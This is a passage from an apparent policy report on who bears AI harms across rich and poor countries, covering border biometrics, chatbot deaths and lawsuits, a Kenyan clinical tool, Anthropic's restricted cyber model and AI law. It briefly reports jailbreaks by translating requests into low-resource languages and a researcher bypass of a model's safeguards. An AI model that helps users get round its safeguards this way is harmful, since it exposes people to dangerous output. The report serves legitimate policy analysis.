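American airports provide a closer test of whether legal status matters, because one agency, CBP, uses the same technology on citizens and non-citizens. Citizens can decline a face scan and show a passport instead, and CBP says it deletes their photographs within 12 hours. Non-citizens generally cannot decline, and CBP can keep their photographs for up to 75 years. The government has a legitimate reason to record when visitors leave, since it needs to know who has overstayed a visa, but this doesn't explain why it needs to keep their photographs for so long.

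This distinction is weaker away from the airport. Biometric Update describes a June 2026 report that CBP agents in Chicago photographed people's faces to verify citizenship, used the app on minors and did not seek consent. The AI Incident Database's *Mobile Fortify* page also records a woman who was observing immigration agents in Minneapolis in January 2026. An agent reportedly said that facial recognition had identified her, and three days later the government revoked her membership of Global Entry, a fast-track scheme for travellers. If her account is right, the match was correct and the harm came from what officials did with it, though the link between the identification and the revocation is inferred from their timing.

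Citizens and state governments have been able to go to court. Illinois and Minnesota sued the federal government in January 2026, and Biometric Update reports that the Illinois case challenges the use of Mobile Fortify among other enforcement tactics. A lawsuit in Maine alleges that DHS used the app to intimidate people who filmed arrests. These cases may also protect immigrants, who are the agents' main targets and have a weaker position in court, but they depend on more powerful allies.

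### Europe's borders

The European Union collects biometric data from rich visitors as well as poor ones. Its Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, records the faces and fingerprints of short-stay travellers from outside the bloc, including Americans and Britons, and normally keeps them for three years. The rules for Eurodac, the EU's asylum database, are stricter. Since June 2026 they have required governments to take the fingerprints and facial images of asylum seekers from the age of six and keep them for ten years. Tourists who refuse can go home, but asylum seekers who refuse risk losing their claims.

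The Greek government had installed two systems in the camps where researchers found that almost nobody recalled consenting to the use of their data. Hyperion controls entry with fingerprints, and Centaur uses cameras and software meant to detect unusual behaviour. After complaints from civil-society groups, Greece's data protection authority fined the migration ministry €175,000 in April 2024 for failing to assess the risks properly and to cooperate fully with its inquiry. The fine went to the state rather than the residents, but they got an official ruling within a few years of the systems' arrival, unlike people under the cameras in Harare.

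Among European experiments, critics most often cite iBorderCtrl, a €4.5 million EU research project that developed a lie detector for travellers. A computer-generated border guard asked questions while software looked for signs of deception in the traveller's face. When a reporter for The Intercept tried it at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019, she answered 16 questions honestly and the software judged four of her answers false. That error rate would be dangerous in an asylum interview, but the project tested the system on volunteers and ended in 2019 without putting it into routine use.

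Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued for access to the project's documents. In 2021 the EU's General Court ordered the release of some of them, including general material on the project's ethics and legality, but let the agency withhold much of the rest to protect the companies' commercial interests. The EU's AI Act has since restricted some uses of emotion recognition, but it has wide exemptions for border control.

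## Commercial release of chatbots, medical assistants and a hacking-capable model

Using a chatbot is voluntary, unlike being entered in a police database. The first harms from commercial AI should therefore appear in rich countries, where people take up new products earliest.

Chatbots reached most countries at once, so their uptake shows who adopts an untested product when nobody selects the users. Two narrower releases each began with a chosen group. Kenyan clinics were among the first in the world to test a chatbot model's medical advice on thousands of patients, and Anthropic gave a model with unusual hacking ability to selected organisations before anyone else.

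### Where people use chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free public website on 30 November 2022. People in most countries could use it from the first day, although the company blocked users in China, Russia and a few other countries.

Microsoft publishes the widest international estimates of who uses such products. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI during a given period from anonymised records of its own software, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. According to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the United Arab Emirates led in early 2026 with 70.1 percent, followed by Singapore, Norway, Ireland and France. The United States ranked 21st, with 31.3 percent. In *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), Misra, Wang and colleagues found a strong correlation between use and national income across 147 economies.

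The table adds figures for the second quarter of 2026 from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

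The gap is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft stresses, but the ratio between the two groups' rates of use has barely changed. Much of the gap also comes from unequal internet access, which Microsoft puts at 90.1 percent in the North and 65.7 percent in the South. Among people with internet access, use in early 2026 was roughly 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South, a much smaller gap.

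The percentages also don't show that most users live in the Global South. Worldwide use of 18.8 percent in the second quarter implies that the region has about four-fifths of the working-age population, so about 68 percent of all users live there, or roughly 680 million people. The estimates are weakest for Africa. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), Microsoft assigns a country its regional average when it has too little data, so many countries south of the Sahara have identical values.

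People in rich countries were thus more likely to try chatbots early, but most of the people now exposed to any flaws in chatbots live in poorer countries. Companies have tried to attract users there. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI made one of its paid plans free for a year in India. This looks like an ordinary attempt to win a large market, since the company was offering Indians the same models it sold to Americans.

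### Deaths and lawsuits

The first deaths that families publicly linked to chatbots happened in rich countries. A Belgian man killed himself in 2023 after weeks of talking to a chatbot on the app Chai. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking to an invented character on the chatbot site Character.AI.

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October, along with Google, which had hired its founders and licensed its technology. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined to rule, at that stage, that a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the product had contributed to the deaths.

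Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in them and that the company had rushed the model's safety tests. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken the company's terms of use. In November, seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides.

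It is very hard to say how many deaths chatbots have caused. Worldwide, about nine people per 100,000 die by suicide each year. Among a billion chatbot users at that average risk, about 90,000 would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and chatbots may also have talked some people out of suicide. To show that a conversation made a difference, a family needs the transcript, which usually means getting into the dead person's account or suing the company that holds it.

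OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. The company gave no breakdown by country, but many of these people must live in places where nobody has sued.

The United States is an unusually good place to bring such a case. The companies have their headquarters and money there, lawyers will work for a share of the winnings, and juries can award large sums. Foreigners can sometimes sue there. Allan Brooks, one of the seven November plaintiffs, is a Canadian who said ChatGPT had drawn him into a delusion. In 2025 OpenAI's standard terms let people in the European Economic Area sue in their home courts, but required most others to use arbitration or courts in San Francisco. A family in Kenya could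 in principle sue in the United States, but would need an American lawyer willing to take the case.

Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks in spring 2023, until the company added age checks and privacy controls.

Some of the resulting protections reached users everywhere. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued, and in November Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. A teenager in Lagos benefits from those changes as much as one in Florida. With consumer chatbots, American children suffered first and their parents' lawsuits helped make the product safer elsewhere, which is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint about who bears the risk. But the parents could do this only because they had a court to sue in, and the fixes they won depend on the software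 recognising distress in whatever language the user writes.

### Why the same model can be less safe in another language

Nearly half the pages in the largest public web archive, a common source of training text, are in English. Roughly one page in 10,000 is in Swahili, which well over 100 million people speak. A model trained on such text learns from far fewer Swahili than English examples of people describing an illness, making a threat or hinting that they want to die.

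The human raters who then train the model to refuse dangerous requests also work mostly in English. This training partly carries over to other languages, because a model represents "how do I make a bomb" in much the same way in English and French, but it carries over less to languages the model understands poorly. Developers then add separate filters that scan messages for danger, and these are also trained mostly on English examples.

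In 2023, researchers could often get past the safeguards of leading models by translating a forbidden request into a language with little training data. Developers have since closed much of that gap. In 2025, government AI safety institutes from several countries, led by Singapore's, ran the same safety tests on two freely downloadable models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The safeguards were on average somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against users who tried to trick the model. The testers also found that automated grading of answers is unreliable in some languages, so a company that relies on it may not notice the weaker safeguards.

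Those were not the strongest models of 2025, and the best ones have improved quickly at general knowledge. Microsoft reports that on a common exam-style test, GPT-3.5 scored 70 percent in English and 50 in Japanese, while GPT-4o scored 89 and 80. On a harder test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese (87 percent) than in English (85). Progress has been uneven across languages, however. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 scored about 81 percent in Yoruba, 88 in Swahili and 91 in Spanish, so it made roughly twice as many mistakes in Yoruba as in Spanish.

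These exams measure knowledge, which is only loosely related to safety. Few people measure safety itself in languages other than English. In 2025, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications on language-model safety and found that even widely spoken languages such as Chinese got little attention compared with English.

Weak performance in a language also reduces some risks. A model that writes clumsy Yoruba is less useful to a fraudster and probably less able to draw a lonely person into months of conversation. Many educated Nigerians and Kenyans also use chatbots in English, so the people most likely to get the worse version are those who speak only a local language. According to Arab News' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), weaker performance outside English is one reason fewer people in such places use the tools. As the models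 improve, more local-language speakers will start using them.

Facebook's expansion in Myanmar shows what can happen when a technology gains many users before safeguards are in place. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) recalls that under 1 percent of people there had internet access in 2011 and about 44 percent had it by 2020, and that platforms spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. Reuters later reported that in early 2015 Facebook had only two people reviewing posts who could read Burmese. Abungu and colleagues predict that future AI will do disproportionate harm in countries with weak institutions, recurring conflict and high trust in technology. Their paper is mostly a forecast, but Myanmar supports its concern about weak checks, since Facebook offered the same product there with far fewer safeguards,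 rather than using the country to test an unfinished one.

Icelandic offers a rough test of whether the gap is due to power or only to market size. It has under 400,000 speakers, about 1 percent as many as Yoruba, so market size alone would give companies no reason to support it. But Iceland's government sent a delegation to OpenAI, and in 2023 the company announced a partnership to improve GPT-4's Icelandic with the help of local volunteers. Iceland's government had access to the company, and Icelanders were rich and had already digitised much of their language, which made the work easier.

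### A medical assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor but diagnoses and prescribes alone. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that uses an OpenAI model to check the officer's work. At key points in a visit, the software sends the typed notes to the model, which returns green for no concern, yellow for advice the officer may read, or red for a warning the officer must read before going on. OpenAI worked with Penda on the first study and presented it as a way to close the gap between what models can do and how clinics use them.

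That study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Some officers had the tool and others did not, and independent doctors rated a sample of the records. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. If these reductions held across all of Penda's visits, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000.

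If 22,000 is 16 percent of the total, the clinics would make a diagnostic error in nearly 140,000 visits a year without the tool, and a treatment error in more than 220,000. Many of these errors are probably minor, such as a missing detail in the patient's history, but their number explains why Penda wanted help. Most of them still occur with the tool.

The study had more oversight than any of the deployments described earlier. Kenya's Ministry of Health, the country's Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County's health department approved it, as did an ethics committee at Amref Health Africa, an African health charity. The national science commission licensed it. The study also passes the *Belmont* commission's test for choosing subjects, since it addressed a problem the clinics had. OpenAI did not need to go abroad to escape a ban. American law exempts some software that advises professionals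 from the rules for medical devices, and American hospitals were already using language models to draft notes and messages to patients.

But OpenAI had an obvious interest in a good result, and the first study showed clear gains only in the quality of decisions. At follow-up, patients whose officer had the tool were slightly less likely to say they were not feeling better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A randomised trial followed, with researchers from PATH, a global health charity, and the University of Birmingham. It assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it, and followed more than 9,600 patients. *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2026.

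The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe and improved decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. According to ReachMD, an American medical broadcaster, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 percent of those whose officer did not.

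With about 4,800 patients in each group, that is a difference of roughly ten people, which chance easily explains. The tool may still have affected health. A simple margin of error, which ignores similarities among patients of the same officer, runs from about a fifth fewer failures to nearly two-fifths more. Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, reports that detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough recover whatever the officer does, so even a large improvement in decisions would prevent few bad outcomes.

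The benefit may lie in rare cases. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri who, with the tool's help, caught signs of a heart defect in an infant. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the problem. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A trial of this size would probably not capture such a case. The tool may also have led to missed diagnoses, where an officer relaxed because the light was green, but reporters are unlikely to hear about those.

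According to Lechuga López and Lara, one reason better decisions may not produce better health is that extra intelligence yields less and less once the shortage is in infrastructure or institutions. Correct advice does little good for a patient who cannot afford the drug or the trip to the specialist. The trial did find lower spending on antibiotics, which helps patients who pay for their own medicine.

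The arrangement is weaker on consent and remedy. Patients never saw the software, and according to ReachMD, the officers kept full responsibility for care. If the model gives bad advice and an officer follows it, the officer, who is the least powerful professional involved, takes the blame. Rich countries normally apply the same rule to such tools, and the alternative, in which nobody present is responsible, would be worse for patients.

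The clinics may also come to depend on the tool. Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, told Time, "We probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this." During the first study, officers triggered fewer red alerts over time, which suggests that they were learning from it. But in Poland, researchers reported in 2025 that doctors who had got used to AI help in colonoscopies found growths in 22 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28 percent before they started using it.

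Kenya is fairly poor and was among the first countries to test this kind of system seriously, so the timing fits the claim that weaker populations go first. The case does not fit the rest of the claim, because a Kenyan company designed the tool, Kenyan authorities could have refused it, outside researchers measured its effects and published a disappointing result, and any benefit went first to the patients who carried the risk. OpenAI gained evidence it can use to sell medical products in richer markets. The main remaining worry is supply, because the clinics rent the model from an American company subject to American law, and in June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off foreign users of another company's models.

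### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not sell the model to the public. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the company feared the model would increase the likelihood of large-scale, AI-driven cyberattacks that year. A model that finds flaws in software can help a program's owner repair them or help a criminal exploit them, so it matters a great deal who has it first.

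Anthropic therefore gave the model to about 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before others had a similar model. The members included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of them American. Access then changed several times in under three months.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
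|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 selected organisations (Mythos Preview) |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The general public, through Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards; selected partners, through Claude Mythos 5, without them |
| 12 June | Nobody: Anthropic disabled both new models |
| 26 June | A limited group of American organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | The general public again (Fable 5); approved organisations only (Mythos 5) |

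#### Who was left out

The best-documented complaint came from the European Union. In *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, a post on a software company's blog, Wondrasek (2026) says the programme began without ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, although Britain's AI Security Institute had access. No European law requires a company to share a model with a government agency, so the European Commission had to negotiate. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join.

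The EU took eight weeks to gain access. It has some 450 million consumers and can fine AI companies. Governments without these advantages had no comparable way to press for access.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how the company chose the 150 organisations it added in June. Each had to meet its security requirements, and each maintained software whose failure could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They worked in areas such as power, water, healthcare and communications. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, names seven of their countries: India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. India is the only one of the seven usually counted as part of the Global South. Anthropic declined to name the organisations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers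 Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so African or Latin American ones may be among them.

The rule seems reasonable because a company with few places to give prevents the most harm by starting with the most widely used software, which mostly comes from a few rich countries. When Microsoft repairs a Windows flaw, it repairs it for users in Malawi as well. But because the rule gives so much weight to the number of people affected, a small country's tax system or hospital records will probably come late in the queue, however much its people depend on them. The rule's effects resemble those of nuclear planners' preference for areas with low population density. It is defensible and does not mention who holds power, but it tends to put the same kind of people last.

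The stronger parties got protection first, although everyone would face danger from attackers with similar tools. This wrong differs from the one alleged at Bikini, because nobody used the model on the excluded countries as a test. Anthropic said it would extend the programme much further and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools.

#### What remained exposed after June

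On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had the "highly robust safeguards" needed for general release. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that blocked dangerous requests or passed them to a weaker model. The safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June. Either way, organisations outside Glasswing had no head start over attackers who could now look for ways round the safeguards.

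Researchers at Amazon soon found a method that, according to American Companies, let users get Fable 5 to produce dangerous output related to finding software flaws. Anthropic called this a narrow bypass, but the US Commerce Department took it more seriously and on 12 June ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals.

According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig. Wondrasek says the company could not sort its users by nationality fast enough to do anything else. ENISA thus lost access to Mythos 5 less than two weeks after joining.

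Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary withdrew the export-control order on 30 June, 18 days after it began. American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 four days earlier. ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

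The episode is an unusually clear example of legal status deciding who gets a technology. The order restricted access by citizenship, so it treated a German bank and a Kenyan clinic alike. The American government counted even its closest allies as foreigners, whereas TWAIL would lead us to expect a division between former colonisers and former colonies. Those allies were better able to complain, though, and French politicians from the far right to the far left cited the order as proof that Europe should not rely on foreign suppliers.

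The new version of Fable 5 includes a filter that, according to American Companies, blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of tested attempts. If the filter blocked exactly 99 percent and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would still have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic can watch for accounts that keep trying and close them, which this calculation leaves out.

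Anthropic said the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, and that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the slowest part of the work. A repair protects only those who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock computers around the world, including those of many British hospitals that had not installed the fix. Organisations with old machines, pirated software or no technical staff are slowest to update, and they are more common in poor countries.

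Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months of June 2026, possibly without safeguards. That period has just begun, and countries that joined no programme will have only the repairs that reached them indirectly. Whether attackers have already done more damage in those countries is unknown. Comparing the damage would require incident reports from both rich and poor countries, but most laws requiring AI companies to file them are in rich countries.

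## Whom AI laws protect and who can claim redress

The European Union had no legal power to make Anthropic share Mythos, although it has the most extensive AI law of any government. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts duties on anyone who builds or uses a system it classes as "high-risk". It does little for people harmed in war or outside the EU, and it protects asylum seekers less well than job applicants.

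### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act protects people based on where they are, not their nationality. Its second article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers companies that sell AI in the EU, organisations in the EU that use it, and foreign organisations whose systems' output is used there. It also covers "affected persons that are located in the Union". The Act therefore protects a Syrian in a Greek camp but not a Greek tourist whom a camera misidentifies in Harare.

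The same article excludes any system used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption as applying to systems designed exclusively for those purposes, but the legal text is broader. Under one of its recitals, the Act does not cover a civilian product when an army uses it, but does cover a military product when the police use it. A European army could therefore use Google Photos for face recognition, as Israel's reportedly did in Gaza, without having any duties under the Act.

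"National security" may be interpreted more broadly than "military". The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's *A dangerous precedent*, a 2024 statement by campaign groups, warns that governments could apply the label to migration control and policing. Courts may not allow this. According to the legal site Verfassungsblog, the exclusion departs from earlier EU case law, and judges may find it hard to separate national security from ordinary public security.

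The EU AI Act gives migrants some protection. A Verfassungsblog post identifies at least four of the Act's bans that may matter at borders. For instance, officials may not refuse someone a visa because software predicts that the person will commit a crime, unless there is already some suspicion. But the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, so a border guard may still use a lie detector like iBorderCtrl. The list of high-risk systems also leaves out software that forecasts migration. Police and migration authorities do not have to enter their systems in the public part of the EU's register, which makes it hard for an asylum seeker to learn that a system exists.

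The rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due on 2 August 2026, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment that summer moved the date for many of them, including those for migration and asylum, to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by governments. The 16-month delay also affects recruitment software, so lawmakers did not single out migrants. The EU's large migration databases, including Eurodac, have until 2030 to comply.

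Police forces helped to write these exceptions. *Automating Authority* (Jones and Lanneau, 2025), a study for the civil-liberties group Statewatch, describes how the European Clearing Board, an informal body of police officers, lobbied on the draft. According to an internal document, the board brought about "important changes" to the governments' position, including on whether to publish which systems the police use. Migrants' groups also lobbied, but without comparable access to interior ministries.

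The Act does not stop European companies from selling abroad what they may not sell at home. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, calls this a dangerous loophole, and Amnesty International's *EU* gives social scoring as an example. Amnesty has also traced surveillance products from French, Swedish and Dutch companies to China's programmes against Uyghurs, and Dutch-made cameras to the police in occupied East Jerusalem. Those sales came before the bans, and ordinary cameras are legal in Europe, so extending the bans to exports would not have prevented all of them.

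A 2021 EU regulation fills part of the gap by letting governments require a licence for surveillance technology that the buyer may use for repression. The main objection to a full export ban is that customers would buy from Chinese suppliers, as Kenya and Uganda did for their cameras. The same argument could be made about equipment for torture or execution, but the EU has banned exports of it since 2006.

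### What California and New York require companies to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely but allows only 72 hours. Neither law is limited to American victims, so a death in Malawi can trigger a report to California's emergency office.

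California requires a report of even one death or injury if it happened because a thief took a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or because the developer lost control of the model. Otherwise, a report is required only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

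The Minab strike killed three times as many people as the threshold requires, and Claude was part of the system that American commanders were using. The strike would still not trigger a report, because condensing documents for officers is not on the list. California's definition also leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". UN investigators consider the strike unlawful, but Anthropic would have to conclude that its own customer had broken the law before it reported anything. Adam Raine's death would probably not count either, since it was one death and nobody had lost control of ChatGPT in the usual sense.

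The EU AI Act is stricter on this point. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", which it defines to include a single death.

| Person harmed | EU AI Act | California and New York reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil in Minab | No, military use | No, not a listed type of incident |
| Asylum seeker in a Greek camp | Partly, mostly from December 2027 | No, camp software is not a frontier model |
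| Passer-by misidentified in Harare | No, outside the EU | No, camera software is not a frontier model |
| Hospital patient in Malawi, after a model hacks the hospital unaided | Possibly, through incident reports | Only if the harm passes the threshold |

A report does not help the victim directly in any of these cases. California keeps the reports confidential apart from an anonymised annual summary, and only its attorney general can sue a company for failing to file a report.

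### Who blocked a treaty on autonomous weapons

EU lawmakers justified leaving armies out of the AI Act partly by arguing that international law is better suited to regulating lethal force. The main forum for that is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In June 2026 the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* urged them to start negotiating a new protocol at their review conference in November, partly because people who launch such weapons will probably not know whom or what they will strike. In August the ICRC said that a draft from the members' expert group was already a sufficient basis for a treaty.

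Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names seven states that led the push for a binding protocol: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026).

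The convention decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. On the first day Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the EU, so delegates had to continue informally. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text changed over the last two days. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but on Friday this became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain. Overnight it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed.

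On 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and to decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a significant step forward. The agreement commits Russia and the United States to work on a text, which they might have refused to do, but either can prevent that text from becoming law. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states seeking rules had given way because they feared leaving with nothing.

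Consensus formally gives Panama the same power as Russia, but a veto is useful only to a state that wants nothing to change. If the convention decided by a two-thirds majority, 86 votes would have been enough, and the 98 states would have won if those merely "open" to a treaty had voted for it. The UN General Assembly votes by majority and passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three in December 2024, but its resolutions are not binding.

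The split does not follow the line between former colonisers and former colonies. Belgium wanted a treaty, while Turkey, which sent the Kargu-2 to Libya, did not. Most of the states that resisted a treaty make or are developing such weapons. Military interest therefore explains the split better than TWAIL does, although Latin American states were prominent supporters of a treaty.

Løvold concludes that states wanting rules must now seek them outside the consensus talks. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs did this when they wrote their own treaties in 1997 and 2008, but China, Russia and the United States joined neither. If those three also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it might still discourage smaller armies and suppliers, but it would not have bound Russia in Zaporizhzhia.

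### Talks on other military AI

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not have applied to Lavender or Maven, because an officer approved each strike. Governments discuss decision-support systems in separate, weaker talks on "AI in the military domain". In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, by 159 votes to two. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views. A series of summits has produced voluntary principles, but at the latest, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration, and China and the United States were not among them.

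When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" on AI but did not describe any. In its account of the meeting, China called for keeping AI under human control. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither side put that in writing. The understanding Bessent described would change little for the people in this report's military cases, since humans took part in the decisions at Barisha, Gaza and Minab. States where American forces have used Maven, such as Somalia and Iraq, took no part in the meeting.

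Poorer states have more of a voice on civilian AI. In 2025 the UN set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue that are open to all regions but limited to non-military uses. Only two of the 11 members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, Kenya and Singapore, are from the Global South, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard.

### Why a foreign civilian can seldom sue

Suppose a family loses a child in a foreign state's air strike and believes that software chose the target. They generally cannot sue that state in their own courts, because states are generally immune from suit in each other's courts for what their armed forces do. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 2012, when it ruled that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by hearing claims over Nazi war crimes. The Court accepted that the crimes were grave but held that immunity still applied.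 The rule keeps judges in one country from passing judgment on another's government, and it prevents wars from each producing thousands of competing lawsuits.

The family can then try the attacker's own courts. The United States lets people sue it for negligence, but not over harm suffered in a foreign country or caused by combat in wartime. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a case brought by relatives of two Yemenis killed by a drone, ruling that judges could not second-guess the decision to strike. A 2012 Israeli law bars damages claims by residents of territory that the government declares hostile, as it did with Gaza in 2014.

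The remaining option is to sue the supplier. Families of the Iranians killed by the USS *Vincennes* sued both the United States and the companies that built the ship's combat system. An appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992, holding that suppliers owe no duty of care to people whom the military harms in combat. American law also protects a contractor from claims over a faulty design if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of.

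Contracts also protect suppliers. A 1958 law lets the Pentagon promise to cover a contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous" work, though no public record shows whether it has done so for AI. Such a promise cannot cancel a victim's claim, because the victim is not a party to the contract, but it can remove the supplier's financial reason to insist on safer use. Contracts also tend to leave the evidence with the customer, so a lawsuit against Anthropic over Claude might have produced very little of it.

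Secrecy may matter more than any of these legal rules, because a family has to show what the software contributed, and neither al-Rawi's relatives nor Barakat had the records to do so.

Courts have sometimes ruled for foreign victims of war. In 2022 a Dutch court held that the Netherlands had unlawfully bombed an Afghan family's compound in 2007, and ordered compensation. In 2024 an American jury ordered a contractor that had supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib prison to pay $42 million to three Iraqis whom soldiers had abused there. That case took 16 years. The victims in both cases knew who had harmed them and how, but victims of a faulty target list usually do not.

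### Audits of AI in poorer countries

An independent audit can establish facts that a victim cannot, but poorer countries have very few. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit of a working system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. The few they did find elsewhere show what goes unexamined:

- **Brazil:** Hospitals had used Robot Laura, which predicts which patients will deteriorate, in more than 8.6 million patient visits by 2021. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned an audit and published it that year. It found gaps in the protection of patients' data.
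- **Argentina:** Officials in the province of Salta used a system to predict which teenagers would become pregnant. A university laboratory in Buenos Aires reconstructed its published method and found contaminated training data and a biased database.
- **India:** Amnesty International tried to audit software that the state of Telangana uses to link people's records, but could not get access to it. Academic audits found that commercial face-recognition services did much worse on Indian faces than on Western benchmarks.

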